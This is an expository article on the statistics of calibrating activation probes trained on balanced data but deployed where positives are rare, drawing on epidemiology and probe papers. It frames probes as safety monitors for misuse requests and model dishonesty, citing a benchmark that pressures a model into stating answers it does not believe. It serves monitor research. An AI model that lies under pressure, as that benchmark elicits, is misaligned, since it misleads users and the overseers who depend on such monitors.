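# Calibration of probes trained on balanced data when the real class frequencies differ

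## Probes, balanced datasets and calibrated probabilities

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a label from a neural network's internal activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a message asks for help with a cyberattack. Researchers usually train probes on half positive and half negative examples, but in use, only one example in a hundred, or one in ten thousand, may be positive. The probe's output looks like a probability, and people treat it as one when they set alarms or choose which cases to review. However, a probability that is right for balanced data is generally wrong when positives are rare.

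The question matters in practice because probes are now used in products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting cyber-offensive requests among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reports that the work informed the misuse probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive because they add very little to the cost of running the monitored model, which computes its activations anyway. The paper's best probes did about as well as a language model prompted to do the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

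### Fitting a linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each of its layers represents every token by a long list of numbers, the activation. In Llama-3.3-70B, the model that McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) probed in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the list has 8,192 entries and there are 80 layers, of which they used the 31st. To fit a probe, one runs labelled texts through the model and saves the activations at the chosen layer. The simplest linear probe then averages over tokens, so that each text becomes one vector x with a label y, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The probe itself consists of a vector of weights w and a constant b:

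z = w·x + b

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The raw output z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The sigmoid function σ converts it to a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 2.2 becomes 0.9 and −4.6 becomes 0.01. Training is ordinary logistic regression, which chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. This loss penalises confident mistakes most. The system flags the message if p exceeds a threshold τ. Other designs weight the tokens by learned attention or take a maximum over them, but they also apply the sigmoid to a single number.

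The class frequencies of the training data enter the probe through the constant b. The derivative of the loss with respect to b is Σ(p − y), which is zero at the minimum, so the fitted probabilities add up to the number of positives, exactly so if the fit puts no penalty on b. *PROBE* (2026), a paper on answering database queries with stand-ins for a language model that need less compute, uses the weighted form of this identity to calibrate its scores. A probe fitted on equal classes gives an average probability of 0.5 over its own training data. If it is refitted on data with one positive in a hundred, the average becomes 0.01. The training rate, π_t, is the share of positives in the fitting data after any reweighting. The deployment rate, π_d, is the share of positives among the cases the probe is used on.

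Some probes do not produce logits. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, subtract the average activation of the negatives from that of the positives and use the resulting direction, scaled to length one, as the probe. Their mean toxicity score was 102.5 at one layer of Gemma-2-2B and 0.43 at one layer of Llama-3.2-1B. These scores are not log-odds, so getting probabilities from them would require fitting a further map from scores to labels.

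### Why the data are half and half

Balancing was already a convention in research on what a network's representations contain. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten tasks for sentence embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole sentence, and gave the classes within each task equal numbers of instances. Six of the tasks have two classes. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on those, so a higher score from a probe is evidence that the embedding holds the information. If only one sentence in a hundred were positive, always answering "no" would score 99%, and accuracy would be nearly useless as a measure.

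Datasets are often balanced because of how they are built. A minimal pair is two texts that differ in the label and in as little else as possible, so a dataset made of such pairs has equal numbers of positives and negatives. Palit and colleagues used ParaDetox for their toxicity probe, a collection of toxic sentences each paired with a detoxified rewrite on the same topic. McKenzie and colleagues told GPT-4o to write pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, keeping the two similar in length, and then to write a matching pair of user messages from each pair.

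Even when the classes are equal in size, another feature may still predict the label. If the long texts in a dataset are mostly positive and the short ones mostly negative, a probe can succeed by detecting length. The remedy is to balance the classes within each length band or topic (stratification), or to sample so that the nuisance feature no longer correlates with the label. Conneau and colleagues used this kind of sampling for a task on the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, since deep trees tend to belong to long sentences. McKenzie's team also removed examples dominated by words such as "minor" or "trivial", which a simple word-counting classifier had relied on too heavily. They report that, even after this filtering, a phrase like "minor wound" could still mislead the probe in a context that really was high-stakes.

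Palit and colleagues, who used 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives per concept, give another reason for balancing the classes, which is that it prevents bias in both the probe's direction and its estimated accuracy. They are right about accuracy, but the argument about direction is weaker for their kind of probe, because each class average depends only on that class's examples. A different ratio would make one of the averages noisier but wouldn't shift it systematically.

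Few people seem to have checked how balancing the classes affects probes. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, noted that the effects of the standard design, including its balanced classes, were unclear. They tried different class ratios, judged the influence "less critical" than that of dataset size or classifier type, and left the matter in an appendix. They wanted to know whether the results for different sentence encoders kept the same pattern across designs. A design choice can preserve that pattern and still change every probability, so their finding is little evidence that the probabilities are reliable.

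A team that wants balance can collect or generate equal numbers of each class, as in the GPT-4o pairs. It can also discard surplus examples of the more common class, as McKenzie's team did to make its evaluation sets exactly half and half. Or it can keep all the examples and give those of the rare class more weight in the loss. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, do this for their linear probes with the "balanced" setting of a standard software library. The setting multiplies the loss on each example by n / (2n_c), where n is the size of the dataset and n_c the size of the example's class. With 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, a mix within the range they tested, each spam email gets weight 88 and each ordinary email about 0.5, so each class has a total weight of 880. Because π_t is calculated from these weights, the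 training rate is one half even though the raw counts are heavily imbalanced.

### Calibration

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are positive. The usual check is a calibration curve. To draw one, labelled cases are sorted into bins by score, and each bin's actual share of positives is plotted on the vertical axis against its average predicted probability on the horizontal axis. The points for a calibrated probe lie on the diagonal. If a bin has an average prediction of 0.3 but 45 of its 100 cases are positive, its point lies above the diagonal and the probe is underestimating the probability of a positive. Points below the diagonal mean that it is overestimating.

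McKenzie and colleagues publish calibration curves for their three best probe designs. Most of the curves run above the diagonal, which they read as consistent underestimation of the stakes relative to GPT-4o, the model that supplied the labels. Calibration was worst on a set of mental-health texts and a set of medical dialogues. They suspect noise in the dialogue results, which is plausible because that test set has only 86 cases, or an average of fewer than nine per bin if split into ten bins. On the mental-health texts, the probes also separated the classes poorly compared with other methods, so it is more likely that they never learned the concept properly. A mismatch in class frequencies can hardly be the main cause of these errors, since the evaluation sets were half positive and the training data came in pairs. The team's two-stage monitor sends the probe's most uncertain cases to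 a larger model. Because a score of 0.5 did not reliably mark where the probe was most uncertain, they picked cases near the median score instead.

Two summary numbers are common. Expected calibration error averages the vertical gaps between curve and diagonal, weighting each bin k by its number of cases n_k:

ECE = Σ_k (n_k / n) · |share of positives in bin k − average prediction in bin k|

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between prediction and outcome, and needs no bins:

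Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better for both expected calibration error and the Brier score, but the Brier score also depends on how well a probe separates the classes. A probe can be well calibrated without being useful. For example, a probe that has learned nothing and answers 0.5 to every case in a balanced test set has an expected calibration error of zero there, but its Brier score is 0.25. A probe that separated the classes with complete confidence and no mistakes would score zero on both.

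### Error rates

Once there is a threshold, a probe's performance on a labelled test set comes down to four counts. Take an invented test set of 200 messages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Negative | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of positives that the probe flags, here 90/100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, here 5/100, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 90/95, or about 95%. The true-positive and false-positive rates are each calculated from one row of the table, so changing the ratio of negatives to positives does not affect them, apart from sampling noise. Precision uses both rows, and it falls as positives become rarer.

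A different threshold would give different counts. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. If the probe could give only two scores, flagged and not flagged, AUROC could be calculated from the table. Of the 10,000 pairs of a positive with a negative, 8,550 would be in the right order and 1,400 would be tied, giving an AUROC of 0.925. AUROC does not depend on class frequencies, and neither do the two rates used to calculate it. It also does not measure calibration, since adding a constant to every logit changes the predicted probabilities but not the order of the scores.

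A probe can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at strict thresholds. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 across test sets, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best of them caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. Class imbalance does not skew AUROC or recall at a 1% false-positive rate, so Tyagi and Heimersheim, who report both, did not need to balance their test set to prevent it. Discarding negatives can even make the 1% threshold less reliable, because fewer of them are left to set it. With 100 negatives, 1% is a single message.

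### Label shift

Statisticians call the mismatch between balanced training data and imbalanced real traffic label shift. The class frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For a probe that detects cyberattack requests, this means that attack requests in real traffic resemble the attack requests in the training set, and harmless requests resemble the harmless ones. Only the proportions differ (π_d ≠ π_t).

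Two other kinds of shift are easy to confuse with a change in class frequencies. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. Kramár and colleagues encountered this when they trained probes on short prompts and ran them on very long ones, where existing designs performed badly. The length of a request doesn't change whether it is an attack, but the probes had not been trained on activations like these. In concept shift, the link between input and label changes. For example, if a company decides that requests for port-scanning scripts, which it used to allow, now count as attacks, the same activations belong to a different class than before.

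Pure label shift is an idealisation, and minimal pairs do not fit it well because a detoxified insult is not a typical harmless message. Pure label shift is still the right starting point because it isolates the effect of the class frequencies.

Suppose a developer fits a probe on equal numbers of positive and negative messages and finds it well calibrated on held-out messages in the same proportion. The developer then runs the probe on traffic in which one message in a hundred is positive and nothing else has changed. If the probe gives a message a score of 0.9, a short calculation with odds shows that the probability of the message being positive is about 0.08.

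## How balanced training data shift a probe's probabilities

When a probe is calibrated on balanced data, nine of every ten messages it scores at 0.9 are positive. In real traffic where one message in a hundred is positive, there are 99 negatives for each positive, instead of one. If nothing else has changed, every nine positives scored at 0.9 now come with 99 negatives instead of one, so the share of positives at that score is 9/108, or about 0.083.

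The same calculation works for any score and any class frequency. Bayes' rule, written with odds, gives the probability that a case with activation x is positive when the share of positives is π:

P(y=1 | x) / P(y=0 | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(x | y=1) / P(x | y=0)]

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, the odds after looking at the activation. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which depend only on the class frequencies. The second is the likelihood ratio, L(x), which measures how much more probable the activation is among positives than among negatives. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

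logit P(y=1 | x) = logit(π) + log L(x)

Under label shift, the distribution of activations within each class stays the same, so L(x) is the same in training and in use. Writing the equation once with the training rate π_t and once with the deployment rate π_d, and subtracting, removes L(x) altogether:

z_d = z_t + logit(π_d) − logit(π_t)

Here z_t is the correct logit for the training data, and z_d is the correct logit in use. They differ by the prior offset, which is the same for every input. For balanced training data, logit(π_t) is zero, so z_t is the log of the likelihood ratio and the offset is log(π_d / (1 − π_d)).

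| Score on balanced data | Correct at 1% positive | Correct at 0.1% | Correct at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.0098 |
| Offset added to the logit | −4.595 | −6.907 | −9.210 |

A score of 0.5 means the activation is not evidence for either class, so the correct probability is the share of positive messages in deployment. If that share is 1%, a message needs a score of 0.99 to have a 50% chance of being positive.

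The derivation holds if the probe is calibrated on the training mix, even if z_t is not the true log-odds given the whole activation, which would be a demanding requirement for a linear probe. Because the score is a function of the activation, its distribution within each class also stays the same under label shift, so the same derivation works with the score in place of x. This relies on a property that van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013) prove in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*: if a calibrated likelihood ratio is treated as a score, the likelihood ratio of that score is the same number. The probe's probabilities can therefore be right even though the score may have lost much of the information in the original input.

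Many probes do not meet even this weaker condition. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a mean expected calibration error of 0.341 for the raw outputs of probes that classify medical statements as correct or incorrect. The prior offset removes only the error that comes from class frequencies.

### Case-control studies and rare wars

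Epidemiologists worked out the effects of balanced samples long before anyone probed a language model. To study a rare disease, they collect people who have it (cases) and often an equal number who do not (controls), then fit a logistic regression that predicts the disease from, say, diet and age. J. A. Anderson showed in 1972 that fitting the ordinary model to such data, as if people had been sampled at random, still gives the right maximum-likelihood estimates for the coefficients. His proof covered only discrete explanatory variables, and Prentice and Pyke (1979) extended it to variables of any kind in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*. If the logistic model is correct, sampling by class biases only the intercept, which is the constant b in a probe.

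Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000) explain in *On the semi-parametric efficiency of logistic regression under case-control sampling* that case-control data cannot supply the missing intercept. Populations with different disease rates and intercepts can produce the same case-control data. Researchers choose the ratio of cases to controls in such a study, so it gives no information about the population. For the same reason, a balanced set of ten million messages gives no more information about π_d than a balanced set of a hundred.

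Political scientists met the problem in the study of war. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a dataset of 303,814 observations, one for each pair of countries in each year since the Second World War, of which only 1,042 were at war. They recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, and then correcting the intercept. With τ for the share of positives in the population and ȳ for their share in the sample, the corrected intercept is

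b − ln[ ((1 − τ) / τ) · (ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) ]

The subtracted term equals logit(ȳ) − logit(τ), so subtracting it adds the prior offset to b. If a researcher kept the 1,042 wars and an equal number of peaceful pairs, the offset would be −5.67. King and Zeng derive the formula from Bayes' rule and show that it also holds for a neural network with a logistic output, where only the last constant has to change. The formula therefore applies to linear probes and to probes that pool tokens by learned attention.

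The result holds only if examples are selected at random within each class. King and Zeng give the example of a study that takes its liver-cancer cases from a local hospital and its controls from the whole US population. Besides having cancer, the hospital patients differ from the controls in having sought medical care and had the right tests. Changing the intercept cannot correct for these other differences.

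### When the log-odds are not linear

The intercept result also requires a correct model, one in which the true log-odds are a linear function of the inputs. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2014) shows what happens when they are not. Suppose a researcher keeps each positive with probability a(1) and each negative with probability a(0). If f(x) is the true log-odds in the full population, then for any f, linear or not, the true log-odds in the retained sample are f(x) + b*, where b* = log(a(1) / a(0)). If f is linear, f + b* is linear with the same slopes, and a regression on the sample will recover those slopes.

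If f is curved, a linear model can only approximate it, and the class frequencies affect where the approximation is closest. Logistic regression fits probabilities, and a given change in the logit changes the probability most when the probability is near 0.5. Changing the class frequencies adds a constant to every logit, which moves different inputs close to 0.5, so the model fits a different part of the curve most closely.

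Fithian and Hastie illustrate this with an invented disease. A tenth of the population has a family history of it, and half the population eats oatmeal. Oatmeal raises the log-odds of disease from −4 to −1 among people with a family history and lowers them from −5 to −10 among everyone else. A model with a single coefficient for oatmeal cannot represent both effects. Fitting it to the whole population gives a coefficient of +1.4, because only people with a family history have risks large enough to matter. Fitting it to equal numbers of cases and controls gives −0.83. In that sample, roughly a quarter of the people who have no family history and don't eat oatmeal are cases, so the protective effect in the larger group dominates the fit. Changing the intercept cannot reconcile the two fits, because oatmeal appears harmful in one and protective in the other.

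The training ratio can therefore affect a probe's direction w as well as its constant. A different direction ranks the cases differently, so even AUROC may change. In another of Fithian and Hastie's examples, the positives make up 1% of the population and have a different spread from the negatives. Regression on balanced classes gives a visibly different boundary from regression on the full population, and a different precision at a given recall.

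It is hard to say how much this matters for real probes. The log-odds are exactly linear if the activations in both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, which describes how the entries of the activation vary together. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) notes that in this case the ideal logistic-regression direction is the difference between the class means, adjusted for the covariance. Real activations are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly, and Fithian and Hastie consider a perfectly specified model unattainable in practice. Even if f is curved, adding the prior offset to scores that are calibrated on balanced data makes them calibrated at the deployment rate. The developer may still lose some accuracy, because a probe trained on the natural mix could have used a better direction.

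### Discarding negatives or weighting the loss

With unlimited data, discarding surplus negatives and giving them less weight in the loss lead to the same probe. Write ℓ for the loss on an example. Keeping positives with probability a(1) and negatives with probability a(0) gives an average loss over the retained examples of

[ a(1) · P(y=1) · E(ℓ | y=1) + a(0) · P(y=0) · E(ℓ | y=0) ] / ā

where ā is the overall share of examples kept. Weighting the classes by w(1) and w(0) gives the same expression with w in place of a and without the division by ā. If the two sets of numbers are in the same ratio, one loss is a constant multiple of the other, so both have their minimum at the same w and b. The argument does not assume that the log-odds are linear, so the two methods agree even when the model is wrong.

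In the earlier example with 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, the developer could balance the classes by keeping 10 ordinary emails at random, so that each is kept with probability 1/175. The developer could instead use the "balanced" weights of 88 for spam and about 0.5 for ordinary emails, which are in the ratio 175 to 1, or include each spam email 175 times. All three methods make π_t one half, so the probes need the same offset in use. With so few examples, the fitted probes would still differ, because discarding ordinary emails loses information about them.

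Weighting the training examples can also undo the balancing. King and Zeng describe multiplying the loss on each positive by τ/ȳ and on each negative by (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ). For a balanced sample from a population with 1% positives, the weights are 0.02 for positives and 1.98 for negatives, which makes the training rate 1% and the offset zero. According to King and Zeng, weighting can outperform correcting the intercept when the sample is large and the model is wrong. This fits the oatmeal example, because the weighted regression estimates the coefficients for the full population.

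With more than two classes, each class's logit includes the log of that class's share of the training data. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that add these logs during training or subtract them afterwards. For two classes, subtracting them is equivalent to applying the binary offset from the training mix to a balanced one. In theory, the coefficient on these logs should be one, but that result assumes unlimited data, and another value worked better on most of the paper's image datasets.

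### Equal priors in probes without a fitted constant

Some probes never fit b to labels, but their classifications can still depend on an assumption about class frequencies. A difference-of-means probe uses the vector from the average negative to the average positive as its direction. The researcher must then choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. A common choice, which Palit's team used for its toxicity probe and the others, is the midpoint between the two averages. Using the midpoint assumes that the classes are equally common.

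A comparison with linear discriminant analysis makes the assumption visible. This older method models both classes as normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₀ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. Its logit is

z = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2) + logit(π)

The first term is the log likelihood ratio, which is zero at the midpoint. The second is the log prior odds. A probe with its threshold at the midpoint omits the second term, so its threshold is correct only if π is one half.

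King and Zeng give the position of the 50% point, where a case is as likely to be positive as negative, for a single measurement with a standard deviation of one in each class. It is the midpoint between the class means plus log((1 − π)/π) / (μ₁ − μ₀), where π is the fraction of cases that are positive and μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of the positive and negative classes. If the means are 2.33 apart and 1% of cases are positive, the 50% point is 1.97 above the midpoint. The average positive is only 1.16 above the midpoint, so a case must score 0.81 higher than the average positive to reach the 50% point.

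Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark popularised difference-of-means probes for language models in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), calling them mass-mean probes. They define the probability that a statement is true as σ(θᵀx), where θ is the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. The formula has no constant term because they first centre the data by subtracting the overall average activation, which on balanced data is the midpoint between the class means. A second version, σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance matrix, is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis and also has no prior term. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses the first version and classifies a sentence as grammatical when θᵀx is above zero.

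Centring puts the 50% point in the wrong place when the data are imbalanced. If 1% of the cases are positive, the overall average is almost exactly the average of the negatives. For symmetrically distributed scores, about half of all negatives would then get a probability above 0.5. Because positives are rare, the 50% point should move towards and even past the positives, but centring moves it towards the negatives.

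The first version of the mass-mean probe has the same scale problem as Palit's toxicity scores. Without Σ⁻¹, θᵀx generally isn't a log-likelihood ratio, so a developer has to convert it to log-odds before adding the prior offset.

Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on equal numbers of true and false statements. It takes unlabelled pairs of statements with opposite truth values, such as a claim about a city and its negation, and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair are far apart. Its loss penalises pairs whose two probabilities do not add up to one, so the average probability over all the statements stays close to one half. The procedure does not depend on how often the statements people actually make are true.

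Marks and Tegmark made the same assumption in a baseline that asks the model directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, whether a statement is true. They set the threshold so that half of the statements are labeled true, which they call calibration, and this raised accuracy by a few percentage points. The rule suited their datasets, but on a collection with 1% true statements, it would mislabel at least 49% of the statements.

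### An example with normal scores

An idealised probe makes it easier to see how class frequencies affect error rates and thresholds. Suppose its logits are normally distributed in each class, with a mean of +2.71 for positives and −2.71 for negatives, and a standard deviation of 2.33 for both.

The means of ±2.71 and standard deviation of 2.33 follow from requiring the probe to be calibrated on balanced data. A calibrated logit z must equal the log of the ratio of z's density among positives to its density among negatives. If both densities are normal with means ±μ and variance s², that log ratio is 2μz/s², which equals z only if s² = 2μ. A μ of 2.71 therefore gives a variance of 5.42 and a standard deviation of 2.33. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer prove that if calibrated log-likelihood ratios are normal in one class, they must also be normal in the other, with the opposite mean and the same variance.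 *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) extends this result to more than two classes.

μ alone therefore determines how well such a probe performs. Its AUROC is Φ(√μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At μ = 2.71, the AUROC is 0.95, and a probe with a threshold of zero misses 12.2% of positives and flags 12.2% of negatives.

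Real scores may not be normally distributed. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer tested the assumption that they are on 25 sets of speaker-recognition trials, and found that a calibration method based on it did as well as logistic regression. They still advise against using the method generally, because it is likely to fail when scores are far from normal. They tested only speaker-recognition scores, so the example is only a convenient model for probes.

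On balanced data, the calibration curve of this probe is the diagonal. At a deployment rate of 1% it becomes:

| Probe's score | Actual share of positives at 50% | Actual share of positives at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.023 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

The calibration curve stays near the bottom of the plot for most of its length and rises steeply at the right-hand edge. The gap to the diagonal is widest at a score of 0.91, where only 9% of cases are positive. About 58% of the traffic scores below 0.1, where the gap is small in absolute terms, but the average score is still 0.18, while the true share of positives is 0.01. Because every point lies below the diagonal, the expected calibration error equals the average score minus the true share of positives, or 0.17.

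The Brier score is 0.088 at both class frequencies because the two classes are mirror images. On balanced data this is a good score, well below the 0.25 of a probe that has learned nothing. At a class frequency of 1%, however, always predicting 0.01 would score 0.0099, so the uncorrected probe's score is about nine times worse than a constant's, even though its AUROC is still 0.95.

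## What the class ratio in training does when examples are few

In the example with normal scores, the prior offset was enough to calibrate the probe at a deployment rate of 1%. Real probes may not be calibrated even on balanced data, because an activation has thousands of entries and a training set may contain only a few hundred texts. With so few examples, the class ratio can change a probe's constant b, how extreme its scores are, and how it ranks cases.

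### Perfectly separable training data

A linear probe with d weights and a constant can produce any desired logits on d + 1 training texts, unless the texts' activations happen to be affinely dependent. A Llama-3.3-70B activation has 8,192 entries, so a probe trained on such activations could perfectly separate 8,193 texts into positives and negatives even if the labels were random.

Ordinary logistic regression has no finite solution when the training classes are perfectly separable. Suppose some w and b give every positive a logit above zero and every negative a logit below zero. Doubling w and b doubles every logit, which moves each probability closer to its label and lowers the loss. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, so the optimal weights grow without limit.

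Developers keep the weights finite by stopping the training early or by adding a penalty on large weights. With the common L2 penalty, the quantity to minimise becomes

Σ loss + ‖w‖² / (2C)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. According to scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a documentation page for a widely used Python library, the library applies this penalty by default, with C = 1.

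On separable data, the penalty determines how confident the probe appears. Take an invented case with two training texts and an activation of a single entry, which is +1 for the positive text and −1 for the negative one. The best b is zero, and the best w depends on C:

| C | Weight w | Probability for the positive text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 7.84 | 0.9996 |

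The effect of the regularization penalty also depends on the size of the activations, because larger activations need smaller weights to produce the same logit. Palit and colleagues measured average toxicity scores more than 200 times larger in one model than in another, so the default C = 1 could be a negligible penalty in the model with the larger scores and a strong one in the other.

Choosing C on validation data may not solve the problem. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried ten values between 0.00001 and 100,000 and kept the one with the highest validation AUROC. This can find a good direction for w, but AUROC does not measure the scale of the scores. With very small training sets, most of the probing methods they compared had a perfect validation AUROC, so it could not distinguish between those methods.

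### Inflated coefficients

Scores can be too extreme even when the classes overlap in the training data. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, show that when the number of features is large, logistic regression coefficients are biased even with five or ten examples per feature, a number often assumed to be enough for roughly unbiased coefficients. They simulated 4,000 examples with 800 features, and set the true coefficients so that about 95% of the true probabilities lay between 0.011 and 0.989. The fitted coefficients were about 1.5 times their true size. With ten examples per feature instead of five, they were still 1.17 times their true size.

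The fitted coefficients were also noisier than the textbook formula predicts. Those with a true value of zero had a standard deviation of about 4.75, rather than the predicted 2.66. Both the inflation and the noise make the model overconfident on new cases. The paper's formulas imply that, with five examples per feature, only about 75% of new cases given a probability of 0.95 are positive. With ten examples per feature, the figure is about 87%.

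These numbers do not apply directly to probes. The theory assumes independent, normally distributed features, no constant term and no penalty. Normality does not seem essential, since Sur and Candès found the same inflation with simulated genetic data in which each feature took only three values. But the entries of real activations are correlated, and developers usually add a penalty.

Probes also tend to have far fewer examples per feature than these simulations. In the setting of Sur and Candès, the classes are almost certain to be separable when there are fewer than two examples per feature, even if the features are unrelated to the label. If the features do predict the label, the classes are separable even with more examples per feature than that. For many probes, the penalty or the stopping time therefore sets the scale of the scores, and it can make them too modest or too extreme.

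The usual measure of this error is the calibration slope. To estimate it, one takes labelled cases that the probe was not trained on and fits

logit P(y=1) = a + s·z

where z is the probe's logit. A slope s below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too modest. A calibrated probe has a slope of 1 and a constant a of zero. If this equation holds at the training rate, label shift adds the prior offset to a and leaves s unchanged. The slope error is therefore a separate problem from the mismatch in class frequencies, and it is already there at the training rate.

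### Solvers that penalise the constant

Some software also penalises the constant b. Without such a penalty, the fitted probabilities add up to the number of positives in the training data. If the penalty includes b²/(2C), the condition becomes

Σ(p − y) = −b/C

When positives are rare, b usually has to be strongly negative, so the probabilities add up to more than the number of positives.

Of the six solvers (algorithms that minimise the loss) compared in scikit-learn's user guide *Linear Models*, only liblinear penalises the intercept, b, which the guide labels "bad". Liblinear treats b as the weight of an extra feature with the same value for every example, and penalises it like any other weight. It was the library's default solver until version 0.22, and according to the documentation for the development version, it will be removed in version 1.12. Tyagi and Heimersheim used liblinear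 for their linear probes, with C = 1.

In an invented dataset of 1,000 texts, 10 are positive and the activations carry no information about the label. The best probe gives every text a probability of 0.01, which requires b = −4.60. With liblinear and C = 1, b is −4.24 and every text gets 0.014, about 40% too high. With 500 positives and 500 negatives, the best b would be zero and the penalty would have no effect. The error shrinks as the dataset grows, because the loss is a sum over examples while the penalty on b stays the same. The error can also occur with balanced data if the activations are not centred, because b then has to compensate for their average.

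### Whether to discard negatives

Developers with few positives usually have plenty of negatives. They can keep all the negatives or discard most of them to make the classes equal. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared these options on two tasks. In the first, probes had to detect spam in the Enron-Spam collection of emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. In the second, they had to detect dishonesty from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to give an answer it does not believe. The imbalanced training sets contained 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for MASK, and the balanced ones contained as many negatives as positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated each experiment with 10 random splits of the data.

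They tested 13 probe designs and report average gains from imbalanced training for the five with the highest AUROC. They also ran the spam probes on SMS messages, which were not in the training data.

| Test data | Positives in training | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron-Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron-Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
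| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With 1 to 10 positives, keeping the extra negatives clearly helped on data like the training data. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared, although recall on MASK still improved by 0.041. The effect on SMS messages was mixed but mostly negative.

Extra negatives help most when positives are very few, as a difference-of-means probe illustrates. If an entry of the activation has variance v within each class, the difference between the class averages has a sampling variance of v/n₁ + v/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With 10 of each, this is 0.2v. Raising the negatives to 1,750 reduces it to 0.1006v, about the same as having 20 of each. With 100 of each, the variance is already only 0.02v, so nearly halving it with extra negatives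 removes much less error. Logistic regression can gain more than this, because it can also use the negatives to estimate which directions vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

This reasoning assumes that the negatives in training resemble those in use. Training on another thousand ordinary Enron emails helps a probe recognise more of them, but it may not help with ordinary text messages, which may be why the gains did not carry over to SMS.

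Part of the measured gain could come from the regularization penalty rather than the extra information. With "balanced" class weights, the examples' total weight is 1,760 when a linear probe is trained on 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, but 20 when it is trained on 10 of each. With C fixed at 1, the penalty therefore counts 88 times as much relative to the loss in the smaller dataset. Tyagi and Heimersheim also compared the two kinds of training with C chosen by cross-validation, but the average gains come from the fixed settings.

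Class weights made the effective share of positives in training one half for their linear probes, whether or not they kept the extra negatives. Their test sets were also half positive, and they did not measure calibration. They kept only test emails that Gemma itself classified correctly, which probably makes the task easier than it would be on real traffic. The study is good evidence for keeping the negatives when ranking matters and positives are very few. It does not compare weighted and unweighted probes on ranking or on the quality of their probabilities.

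Kantamneni and colleagues varied the class ratio more systematically. They used 113 datasets and 19 shares of positives between 5% and 95%, with the same share in the training and test sets. They tested whether adding probes trained on the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text, to a set of standard methods would improve the AUROC of the method that did best on validation data. On average, adding these probes made no meaningful difference at any ratio.

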